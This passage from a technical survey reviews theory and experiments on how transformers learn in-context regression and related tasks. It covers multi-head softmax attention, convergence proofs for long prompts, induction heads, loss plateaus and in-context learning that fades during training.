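He and colleagues describe the trained layer as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. The best possible predictor on this task is ridge regression with the right penalty. As $d$ and $N$ grow with a fixed ratio $\xi = d/N$, they proved that the centred step's error is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1 + \xi\sigma^2)(1 + \sigma^2 + 1/\xi)}$$

times the best possible error, provided $\sigma^2 + 1/\xi > 1$. For the noise and the ratio in their experiments, the bound is 2.1.

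Both errors include the noise in the query's own label, which no method can predict. In the limit with $\xi = 1/8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the centred step has an error of 0.221 and ridge regression 0.114, a factor of 1.9. Subtracting the noise of 0.1 leaves 0.121 and 0.014, a factor of 8.6. The bound grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, because ridge regression then solves long prompts exactly and a single gradient step does not. Extra heads remove the disadvantage of softmax attention, but the layer still takes only one gradient step.

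### How much a second head is worth

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, had compared one softmax head with two by calculating their losses on long prompts rather than following training. Both losses fall in proportion to $1/N$, but the constant is smaller for two heads. In five dimensions without noise, their formula gives a single head a minimum loss of about $19/N$. For two heads, they analysed a family with output strengths $2v$ and $-v$, whose loss can fall to about $8/N$. This family excludes He and colleagues' pairs, whose outputs sum to zero and whose loss approaches the $6/N$ of a gradient step.

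Cui and colleagues also trained single heads from ten random starts. In nine runs the key-query matrix became a multiple of the identity, positive in five and negative in four. The two signs give the same loss, because flipping the signs of all inputs and labels leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged. But the heads compute different functions. A positive head gives the most weight to the examples most similar to the query, while a negative head gives the most weight to the least similar ones and reverses their labels. A pair of heads with opposite signs averages the two predictions, which cancels the errors due to the average label.

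Cui and colleagues also added a trained layer that maps each token into a wider space before the heads divide it up. At a width of 256, the error fell from 0.161 with one head to 0.0059 with eight and 0.0014 with sixteen. Without such a layer, He and colleagues saw no gain beyond two heads. The heads must also be wide enough. At a total width of 6, three heads of width 2 had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.42 for one head of width 6, because a key-query matrix of rank 2 cannot compare inputs along all five directions.

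The advantage of several heads can reverse when the test prompts change. Cui and colleagues trained networks on ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts whose examples all lie very close to the query. The error was 0.41 with one head and 1.12 with sixteen. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Every label in these prompts is already nearly the right answer. A single smoother returns that answer multiplied by $\mu$, and a $\mu$ of 1.64 would produce an error of 0.41. Opposite heads compute almost the same number, so their contributions cancel and the prediction is near zero.

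### Correlated inputs and longer prompts

He et al. repeated the two-head experiment with inputs whose neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.5. The heads again became opposite, but their key-query matrices were now $\omega\Omega$ and $-\omega\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is no longer a multiple of the identity. The layer takes a preconditioned gradient step on centred inputs.

The learned $\Omega$ resembles the inverse of the input covariance $\Lambda$. For these inputs, however, $\Lambda^{-1}$ is exactly zero two or more places away from the diagonal, while $\Omega$ has small nonzero entries two places away. The best preconditioner for a linear head also has small nonzero entries there. It is the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ from the 2023 theorem, with $d\sigma^2$ added to the trace to allow for label noise. He and colleagues conjecture that $\Omega$ is close to this matrix, but they did not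 prove it.

Softmax layers also generalised better to prompts longer than those in training. After training on prompts of 40 examples, the error of the softmax layers kept falling up to 100 examples, while that of a linear layer began to rise beyond 40. The linear layer's weights include a fixed factor of 1/40, so with 100 examples its predictions are 2.5 times too large. For the best linear head, this gives a loss of about 1.6 above the noise, compared with 0.07 for the centred step. Zhang and colleagues' linear head avoids this problem by dividing by the current number of examples, so the comparison reflects a difference in normalisation.

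### Two tasks and three heads

He et al. trained a layer on prompts that each contained two tasks in six dimensions. The first label depended on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. With one head, the layer learned a single smoother for both tasks, which gave somewhat more weight to the two shared coordinates (0.50 against 0.42). With two heads, it learned one opposite pair that served both tasks. With four heads, it learned a separate pair for each task, and each pair ignored the coordinates its task did not use.

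The layer with three heads did as well as if each task had its own pair. He and colleagues call this superposition, because every head works on both tasks at once. One head was negative for both tasks and another positive for both, while the third was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The weights below are an idealised version of this arrangement, where $\omega$ is a small number:

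| Head | Coordinates 1–2 | Coordinates 3–4 | Coordinates 5–6 | Output for task 1 | Output for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | $-\omega$ | $-\omega$ | $-1/(3\omega)$ | $-2/(3\omega)$ |
| 2 | $\omega$ | $\omega$ | $0$ | $2/(3\omega)$ | $1/(3\omega)$ |
| 3 | $-\omega$ | $0$ | $\omega$ | $-1/(3\omega)$ | $1/(3\omega)$ |

The three heads' outputs for each task sum to zero, so the average labels cancel. How strongly a task uses a group of coordinates is the sum, over the heads, of each head's key-query weight for that group times its output for the task. For task 1, this sum is 1 on coordinates 1 to 4 and 0 on coordinates 5 and 6. For task 2, it is 0 on coordinates 1 and 2 and 1 on the rest. Each task therefore gets a gradient step on exactly the coordinates it needs.

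Two heads cannot do this. If their outputs must sum to zero for each task, the outputs for the second task are a multiple of those for the first, so the layer cannot treat the coordinates differently for the two tasks. The same argument suggests that $T$ tasks need only $T + 1$ heads, rather than the $2T$ needed if each task had its own pair. He and colleagues tested only two tasks, and the arrangement the three heads learned varied from run to run.

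## 2025 to 2026: long prompts, and losses other than squared error

One softmax head and an opposite pair differ in their random error, which shrinks as prompts get longer. With infinitely many normally distributed examples, both can compute the same function of the query as a linear attention head. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) uses this equivalence to extend the 2023 convergence theorem for linear attention to a softmax head.

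### Why softmax becomes linear

Suppose the example inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$. For a query $x_q$, an example with input $x$ has the score $x \cdot c$, where $c = W x_q$ is the score vector. Softmax multiplies the density of the inputs by $e^{x \cdot c}$ and rescales the result. Completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\left(x \cdot c - \tfrac12 x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x\right) = e^{\frac12 c^\top \Lambda c}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x - \Lambda c)^\top \Lambda^{-1} (x - \Lambda c)\right).$$

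The first factor on the right does not depend on $x$, so it cancels when softmax normalises the weights. The second factor is a normal density with the same covariance as before and with mean $\Lambda c$. The weighting therefore moves the distribution without changing its shape. The average input under the attention weights is $\Lambda W x_q$, and since the labels are $w \cdot x$, a head with output strength $u$ predicts

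$$\hat y = u\, w^\top \Lambda W x_q.$$

A linear head makes the same prediction in the limit, because $\frac1N \sum y_i x_i$ approaches $\Lambda w$.

This works only for normal distributions. If the inputs are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the weighted average is $\tanh c$, which is 0.46 for $c = 0.5$, close to the linear answer, but stays below 1 however large $c$ becomes. The mean also has to be zero. If the inputs have mean $m$, softmax returns $m + \Lambda c$, and the extra $m$ adds a constant to every prediction.

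With a finite prompt, the head can only approximate the shift by reweighting the examples in the prompt. In one dimension with variance 1, a score vector of 3 moves the mean from 0 to 3, but only about one in 740 inputs exceeds 3. A prompt of 1,000 examples would have one or two such inputs, and they would dominate the average. The sharper the head's attention, the longer the prompt must be for the limit to be a good description.

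### From infinite prompts back to finite ones

Boursier and Boyer bounded the gap between a finite prompt and the limit for all sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average squared gap between the two outputs is at most

$$c_1\, \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln N}{N^{c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the weights and the dimension. The difficulty in the proof is that the exponentials in the softmax can occasionally be enormous. When they are moderate, the sums in the numerator and the denominator are each close to their averages. When one is enormous, the output is still a weighted average of the values in the prompt, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. A similar bound holds for the gradients, which is what an analysis of training needs.

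Now run gradient flow twice from the same weights, once with prompts of $N$ examples and once with infinitely long prompts. As long as both runs stay in a bounded region, their gradients differ by at most some $\varepsilon_N$ that goes to zero as $N$ grows. If $M$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, Grönwall's inequality gives

$$\|\theta_N(t) - \theta_\infty(t)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon_N}{M}\left(e^{Mt} - 1\right).$$

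The right side grows exponentially with time, so this bound only guarantees that the two runs stay close for a limited time. Boursier and Boyer therefore first choose a time at which the infinite-prompt run has almost finished, and then a prompt long enough that the finite-prompt run is still close to it at that time. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the finite-prompt run ends with a loss at most slightly above that of the infinite-prompt run.

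For in-context linear regression, Zhang and colleagues' 2023 analysis covers training on infinitely long prompts. From their special starting weights, training reaches $uW = \Lambda^{-1}$, and the model makes no error on noiseless labels. So for any target loss above zero, training the softmax head gets below that target once prompts are long enough. This result holds for any input covariance with positive variance in every direction, and it is the first convergence guarantee for softmax attention on regression with correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues' theorem for several heads requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, although it also gives convergence rates.

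The theorem guarantees a low loss, but doesn't determine which weights training ends at for a fixed $N$. With infinite prompts, every pair with $uW = \Lambda^{-1}$ is a minimum, and the balanced start leads to the one with $u = \|W\|_F$. For white inputs in 100 dimensions, this gives $W = 0.32\,I$. On finite prompts, the best single head has $W$ close to $0.1\,I$, and by He and colleagues' approximation the random error is about 800 times as large at $0.32\,I$. A finite-prompt run should therefore keep drifting along the curve of minima after first coming near it. Boursier and Boyer acknowledge that they prove the weights are close to the limiting weights only at a suitably chosen time.

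Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, could prove more on a task without this freedom. Their softmax head reconstructs each token as a weighted average of all the tokens in the prompt, including the token itself, and uses a single vector as both key and query. With infinitely long prompts, the loss has only two minima, which point in opposite directions along the leading principal component of the inputs. Because these minima are isolated, a small change in the loss does not remove them. For long enough prompts, gradient flow from almost every starting point converges to a minimum near one of them.

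### How long a prompt has to be

The proofs do not give a usable prompt length. In Boursier and Boyer's explicit bound, if $\sigma$ and the largest singular value of the key-query matrix are both 1, the slowest term is proportional to $\ln N / N^{1/192}$, which increases with $N$ until the prompt has about $10^{83}$ examples.

Actual convergence is much faster. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, measured how the average output of an attention layer approaches its limit as the number of tokens grows. In their simulations with normally distributed tokens, the error fell roughly as $N^{-\beta}$ with

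$$\beta = \frac{1}{2(1 + H^2)}, \qquad H = \left\|\Lambda^{1/2} W \Lambda^{1/2}\right\|_{op}.$$

They call $H$ the attention horizon. It is large when the head attends sharply along directions in which the tokens vary a lot. Halving the error takes about four times as many tokens when $H$ is close to 0, as in ordinary averaging, 16 times as many at $H = 1$, and about 1,000 times as many at $H = 2$. Chen and colleagues' trained heads have $H = 1/\sqrt d$, which gives an exponent of 0.45 for ten-dimensional tasks, so regression is a fairly easy case. Bohbot and colleagues also found exponents below ½ in the language models BigBird and BERT on real text, where larger horizons again went with slower convergence. Their proven bound for normally distributed tokens has the same exponent as the simulations, but their bound for general sub-Gaussian tokens guarantees only a slower rate. Both bounds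 cover outputs but not gradients, so they cannot replace the weaker bounds in the training proof.

Boursier and Boyer's experiments used 5-dimensional inputs, label noise and prompts of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. They trained the key, query, value and output matrices separately from random weights, a setup the theorem does not cover. The weights of the softmax and linear heads stayed closer together during training as prompts got longer. The linear head had the lower loss at every length, by a margin that shrank as $N$ grew, and both losses approached the noise level. When neighbouring input coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, convergence to the best possible loss was slower and the gap between the two runs was more erratic. Softmax training was more stable than linear training, which sometimes failed and had to be restarted with another random seed.

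The theorem also covers only one head with a merged key-query matrix. The gradient bounds extend to separate keys and queries, so a result for separate weights in linear attention might carry over in the same way. The method is less promising for several heads. In the limit, only the sum $\sum_h u_h W_h$ affects the prediction, so the limit cannot explain why training produces opposite pairs of heads. The advantage of a pair lies entirely in the error that the theorem treats as negligible.

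### Imitating gradient descent with a softmax head

In classification, softmax can do exactly what it only approximates in regression. Suppose each label is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the side of a hidden plane on which the input lies, so that $y_i = \mathrm{sign}(\theta^\star \cdot x_i)$. Logistic regression is the classical way to estimate $\theta^\star$. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use a close relative of its usual loss,

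$$\ell(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}, \qquad z_i = y_i x_i.$$

Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla \ell(\theta)}{\ell(\theta)} = \frac{\sum_i z_i\, e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}.$$

This is a softmax average of the $z_i$ with scores $-\theta \cdot z_i$. If the example tokens contain the $z_i$ and the query token contains the current guess $\theta$, a head with key-query block $-I$ and value block $\tilde\alpha I$ adds exactly one step of normalised gradient descent to the guess. A stack of such layers takes one step per layer. Unlike plain gradient steps, normalised steps do not shrink as the loss falls.

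Zhang and Cao then trained a single softmax layer to imitate a different algorithm, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. The inputs were normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the starting guess $\theta_0$ and the hidden $\theta^\star$ were random vectors of length 1. The training loss was the average squared distance between the layer's output and the teacher's. All weights started at zero. Zhang and Cao proved that gradient descent then changes only two numbers, a value strength $C_1$ and a key-query strength $C_2$, with every other entry staying at zero. If the number of examples is at least of order $d^2$ and the learning rate is small enough, these numbers converge to a point within order $1/d$ of

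$$C_1 = \alpha\, e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad C_2 = 1.$$

The excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step. These weights implement normalised gradient descent on slightly rescaled inputs, although training never exposed the layer to that algorithm.

The training loss cannot reach zero because the student cannot match the teacher's step on every prompt. The teacher's step, $-\alpha \nabla\ell(\theta_0)$, equals a normalised step multiplied by $\alpha\,\ell(\theta_0)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. The student's factor is fixed at $C_1$, because softmax always divides by the sum of the exponentials. For $\sigma = 1$ and long prompts, the teacher's factor is $0.52\,\alpha$ if the starting guess is correct, $1.65\,\alpha$ if it is at right angles to $\theta^\star$, and $2.77\,\alpha$ if it points the opposite way. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles,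 so training settles on a factor of about $e^{1/2}\alpha = 1.65\,\alpha$.

The two algorithms are hard to tell apart on the training prompts because, in 100 dimensions, the teacher's factor typically varies by only about 8%. They differ clearly when the layer runs repeatedly. Once the guess has the right direction and a length of 3, the teacher's factor has fallen to $0.24\,\alpha$, while the student still uses $1.65\,\alpha$. Repeating the trained layer $L$ times works, unlike repeating von Oswald and colleagues' linear head without shrinking its steps. Zhang and Cao proved that, for a broad class of input distributions beyond the normal one used in training, the direction of the guess approaches $\theta^\star$ with an error of at most order $1/L$ plus $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

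This is a clear example of training that converges to something other than its target, because the proof identifies both algorithms and the difference comes from the architecture. Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may "discover algorithmic mechanisms distinct from the supervising algorithm". That reads a lot into the result, because any positive $C_1$ and $C_2$ give some version of normalised gradient descent. Once training is confined to these two numbers, it determines only the step size and the scale of the inputs. Training can recover the teacher when a softmax model can express it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, proved this outside in-context learning, for a one-layer model whose attention depends only on token positions.

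### Reinforcement learning from a nearby start

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and it receives rewards. SARSA, a classical method, estimates the future reward from an action as $\theta \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a feature vector that describes the state and the action. After each move, it compares this estimate with the reward received plus a discounted estimate for the next move. Over $n$ moves it updates

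$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i} \delta_i\, \phi_i, \qquad \delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\, \theta \cdot \phi_{i+1} - \theta \cdot \phi_i,$$

where $r_{i+1}$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed that one linear attention head can carry out this update exactly. Each example token holds $\phi_i$, $\gamma\phi_{i+1}$ and $r_{i+1}$, and the query token holds 1 and $\theta$. The key-query matrix can then combine them so that each score is the error $\delta_i$. The value is $\alpha\phi_i$, and the head adds up the products. They built a similar head for actor-critic, a method that also adjusts the agent's policy directly.

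Liang and Lai trained the head to imitate SARSA with a squared loss. The weights that achieve zero loss form a curve, because the keys and values can be rescaled against each other without changing the output. They proved that gradient flow converges exponentially fast to a point on this curve if it starts close enough. The proof also requires that, across the training environments, the features, rewards and current estimates are bounded and vary in every relevant direction, and that errors in the key-query weights do not cancel errors in the value weights.

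The theorem applies only when training starts very close to the curve. With 36 features and a step size of 0.2, as in the paper's SARSA experiment, its constants require a starting distance below 0.015, while weights of zero are about 4.5 away. The theorem therefore rules out instability at the constructed weights, but it does not show that training finds them from an ordinary start.

The experiments suggest that training does find the construction. Liang and Lai started the relevant blocks at small random values and the rest at zero, and trained with Adam on 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions. The learned blocks matched the construction up to scale, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new environments, the head improved the agent's policy almost exactly as SARSA did. A single softmax head fell short of the teacher, and the convergence analysis does not cover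 softmax.

### Nonlinear functions on a finite set of inputs

Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, kept the squared loss but let the hidden rule be nonlinear. They extended Huang and colleagues' setting, in which every input comes from a fixed set of $K$ vectors. The vectors must be a distance of order $\Delta$ apart but no longer have to be at right angles. The functions can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For each vector $v_k$, the function's value at some other vector must differ from its value at $v_k$ by an amount of order $L\Delta$. Without this last condition, the model might be able to fit the labels without learning to tell the vectors apart.

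The model is one softmax head with a merged key-query matrix that starts at zero and a fixed output-value weight. Prompts must have at least on the order of $K^3$ examples. For functions with $L$ below a threshold, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ brings the loss down to order $\epsilon^2$ within a number of steps of order

$$\frac{K \log(K/\epsilon)}{\eta\, \delta^2 L^2 \Delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ measures how unevenly the vectors may appear in a prompt. Steeper functions speed up training because their labels differ more. Above the threshold, the gradients become so large that training needs smaller steps, and the bound gains a factor of $1/\epsilon$. In both cases the score of the matching examples grows quickly at first and then more slowly, while the other scores fluctuate.

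At convergence, nearly all the attention is on examples whose input equals the query, so the head again looks up a label instead of taking a gradient step. This explains how such a simple layer can handle almost any nonlinear function, including ones absent from training. A function on $K$ fixed inputs is just a list of $K$ values, and the prompt contains them all. Li and colleagues do not show that the head can predict the function at any other input. The prompt length needed also grows quickly with $K$. For 100 possible inputs, $K^3$ is a million examples.

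## 2022 to 2026: plateaus in standard transformers, and whether the solution lasts

No convergence proof covers the transformers in everyday use, so the evidence on what training finds in them comes from experiments. The best-documented finding is the induction head, a circuit that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

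### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) traced the circuit to two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it. The later head, called the induction head, can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token and raise the probability that the attended token comes next.

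Von Oswald and colleagues needed the same copying step when inputs and labels sat in separate tokens, and they suggested that an induction head could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. The algebra is simple if each token is a vector with a single 1 in its own position. Let $x_i$ be a token in the text, $y_i$ the token after it and $x_q$ the current token. Then $x_i \cdot x_q$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, so one gradient step from zero predicts

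$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),$$

which counts how often each token has followed the current one. A softmax head divides by the number of matches instead of $N$, as in the lookup that Huang and colleagues proved training finds for inputs from a fixed set.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models during training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, a broader notion than learning from worked examples. The drop was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, developed no induction heads and little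 in-context learning.

Two interventions suggest that the link is causal, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention layer so that each key could mix the current token with the previous one, which lets a single layer act as an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, and had only 15 snapshots of those models' training. They warn that the window may be when a model first learns to combine layers at all, which could produce other mechanisms at the same time.

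*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small transformer that had to find the right label in its prompt. After a sudden drop in loss, the network reached 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98%, so the network was solving the task with its second-layer induction heads. Before the drop, the first-layer heads had also helped reduce the loss, so the network had relied on a different solution.

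### Short contexts before long ones

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) identified such an intermediate solution exactly. They trained networks on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence has its own chain with two or three possible tokens, so the network has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

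A crude method counts how often each token occurs (unigram statistics). The right method counts how often each token follows the current one (bigram statistics). After the sequence A B A B A B A, the unigram estimate of the probability that B comes next is 3/7, because three of the seven tokens are B. All three earlier A's led to a B, and the bigram estimate is

$$\frac{3+1}{3+2} = 0.8,$$

where the added 1 and 2 reflect that all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand.

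Two-layer attention-only transformers first predicted every token with equal probability, then quickly moved to unigram statistics and stayed there for a long time, and finally switched abruptly to bigram statistics, with a loss close to the best possible. By the end of training, their attention patterns matched those of a bigram solution the researchers had built by hand. The first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. One-layer transformers never switched to bigram statistics.

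To find out why training takes the detour, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two sets of weights. A matrix $W$ compares tokens, as the second layer does, and a vector $v$ sets how far back the first layer looks. From a uniform start, the first gradient step pushes $W$ the right way, because its entries for matching tokens grow about four times as fast as the others. But it pushes $v$ mostly towards the current position, which is useless for bigrams. Looking back one position becomes the strongest choice only at the second step, once $W$ has begun to favour matches. If $W$ is still nearly uniform while $v$ favours the current position, the model in effect counts single tokens. The analysis also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back by any odd number of tokens, and they saw this pattern in real transformers too.

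They proved that two gradient steps can reach the bigram solution, but only with a different loss and with specially chosen chains for the second step. Their experiments are closer to ordinary training. When they trained transformers on chains in which single-token counts carry no information, the models learned much faster and did not stall for long, even when tested on the original chains. The simple solution based on single-token counts therefore seems to delay the correct one rather than help the model learn it.

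When each token depended on the previous two tokens, transformers with three heads per layer passed through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram predictions in turn. Transformers with one head per layer did not progress beyond bigram predictions.

### Why the loss stalls at each stage

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that solutions which use too short a context are nearly stationary, meaning that the gradient there is close to zero. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the network's probabilities for the token after a sequence $x$, and $p(\cdot \mid x)$ the true ones. The gradient of the population loss with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

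$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left\langle\, p_\theta(x) - p(\cdot \mid x),\; \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rangle.$$

Suppose the next token depends on the last two tokens, but the network uses only the last one. Its error on a given sequence is not zero, but if it predicts the right probabilities given the last token alone, its errors average to zero over all sequences from the same source that end in that token. If the derivative on the right also depends only on the last token, the errors still cancel when multiplied by it, so the gradient is zero.

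For a simplified two-layer softmax transformer, Varre and colleagues constructed weights at which the gradient goes to zero as sequences get longer and the attention gets sharper. At these weights, heads that could read further back output zero, and the second layer does not use their output. The attention is so sharp that positions without a match get almost no weight, and a small change in the scores cannot alter that. Linear attention stalls in a similar way near its saddle points.

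The theorem does not establish that training visits these points or how long it stays at them, but training did visit them in a simulation with five possible tokens, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads. On the first plateau, both heads spread their attention evenly over past tokens. On the next, both attended to the previous token, which is the bigram solution. Then one head switched its attention to the token before that, and the loss dropped to its final level. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that for sequences of finite length it is unclear which estimator transformers compute, even at the end of training.

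### What the network computes on a plateau

A network can learn part of a task before its loss leaves a plateau. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained 12-layer transformers on prompts with 120 input-label pairs. In linear regression with hidden rules that average to some vector $\mu$, the network on the plateau predicted $\mu \cdot x_q$, the best prediction possible without using the examples. In the usual case where $\mu$ is zero, it predicts zero. When the researchers mixed several kinds of task, the network on the plateau already used the examples to identify the kind of task and gave the best fixed answer for that kind, but it had not yet learned to infer the particular rule.

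In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) found a similar plateau in matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a matrix whose rows are combinations of a few basic rows. They trained a four-layer BERT model on 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 with 30% of the entries hidden. Until about step 15,000, the model copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the hidden ones. Its error on the hidden entries was 0.224, almost the same as the 0.222 from always predicting zero. The error then fell sharply and ended near 0.013. The trained model was more accurate than nuclear norm minimisation, the classical method for this problem, so it had not learned that method.

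Networks that output whole sequences can repeat themselves during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then write the sums of neighbouring pairs modulo 17. They used linear attention to rule out the small gradients that softmax can cause. The network soon got the first output right but mostly repeated itself after that. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the next one. The repetition arose because the hidden vectors at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Neither the repetition nor the parallel vectors were present at the start of training.

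Gopalani and Hu found that the attention weights improved during the loss plateau. The share of attention on the positions that matter for each output rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8, and part of the rise came before the loss dropped. Multiplying the attention on these positions by 10 from the start sped up training and held the peak similarity to about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the key and query weights and the embeddings at their final values and trained the rest from scratch. Supplying the final nonlinear sublayer or the final embeddings instead did not help.

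Good attention weights are not enough to end the plateau unless the other layers can learn to use them. When Gopalani and colleagues copied the final attention weights into the matrix-completion model during its plateau and did not train it further, its error on the hidden entries stayed at 0.225.

Language models go through something similar very early in training. Gopalani and Hu ran published training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, on 100 science questions. The similarity between hidden vectors started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers consisted of one repeated token. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. Researchers have not explained why training starts with repetition or why attention is slow to learn.

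### Training data that shortens the plateau

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, attributed plateaus to a different part of the network, the part that interprets an input without using the examples. Their prompts consist of images of 3D objects that differ in six properties, such as colour and shape. In each prompt, one hidden property determines the labels, and its values are paired with labels at random. The network must recognise the properties of each image and work out from the examples which one determines the labels.

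When the pairing changed from prompt to prompt, the network got worse at recognising properties during training. The researchers measured this with small auxiliary classifiers that read the properties from the network's hidden vectors. Across tasks of different difficulty, plateau length increased roughly linearly as this recognition score fell. They suggest that training does not push a network to read the images better while it cannot yet use the examples.

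They tested this by improving recognition directly, in three ways. The first method started training with a single fixed pairing, which makes the examples easy to use, and switched to random pairings after a few epochs. The second mixed the two kinds of prompt half and half throughout training. The third added a loss term that rewards the network for identifying all the properties of each image. Each method shortened the plateau. A network with 6.69 million weights trained on mixed prompts for 20 epochs matched the accuracy of one with 13.88 million weights trained on random pairings alone for 50 epochs. Rewarding the network for identifying the hidden property hardly helped.

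The remedy works only when poor recognition is what limits learning. On a linear task, where the label is the sign of $w \cdot x$, the extra loss term made a large difference only with more than 30 input dimensions, where the network also represented its inputs poorly. On a language task with movie-review sentences, mixed prompts did worse than random pairings for the first 30 epochs and better after about 35.

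Kim and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which is to train on several tasks at once. They used six, with 10-dimensional inputs. Four were regression tasks. The other two were parity tasks, in which the inputs are +1 or −1 and the label is the product of two or three hidden coordinates. The batch always held 64 prompts, divided equally among the tasks. The table shows the average number of steps before the loss left its plateau:

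| Task | Alone | Three tasks together | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Linear regression, 3 active inputs | 33,800 | 5,300 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 5,100 | 2,400 |
| Leaky ReLU regression | 9,700 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| Parity of two coordinates | over 1,000,000 | 6,600 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three coordinates | over 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |

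The network needed about 2.3 million linear regression prompts to leave the plateau when trained on that task alone, and about 20,000 when trained on the mixture. The theory of a single linear head predicts a gain of at most 17% from mixing two families of linear rules, so it explains little of this speedup. The parity results show that a network that appears unable to learn a task after a million steps may learn it in a few thousand if the data includes other tasks.

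Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some structure, and that learning it takes up most of the plateau. When they saved a network as it left the plateau on one task and continued training it on another, the second plateau was much shorter. To test whether the shared structure is an induction head, they first trained networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves exactly. This did not significantly shorten the plateaus on the other tasks, so the structure remains unidentified. The result also means that, even if induction heads can be viewed as a form of gradient descent because the two may obey the same formula for suitable inputs, training a network on one does not help it learn the other faster.

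Adding a second task tends to shorten the plateau, but there are exceptions. Adding quadratic regression did not shorten the plateau on a task built from random automata (simple rule-following machines), although adding the automata task shortened the plateau on quadratic regression. In one language task, the network must learn from five examples which of four words to pick. Training on that task alone produced a plateau of more than 180,000 steps, and adding a two-word version cut it to 3,200.

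### In-context learning that fades

In all these experiments, the network needs the examples in the prompt because the rule or the labels change. If the training data also lets it store the answers in its weights, in-context learning may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images each. A prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight belonged to the right class, so the network could copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels.

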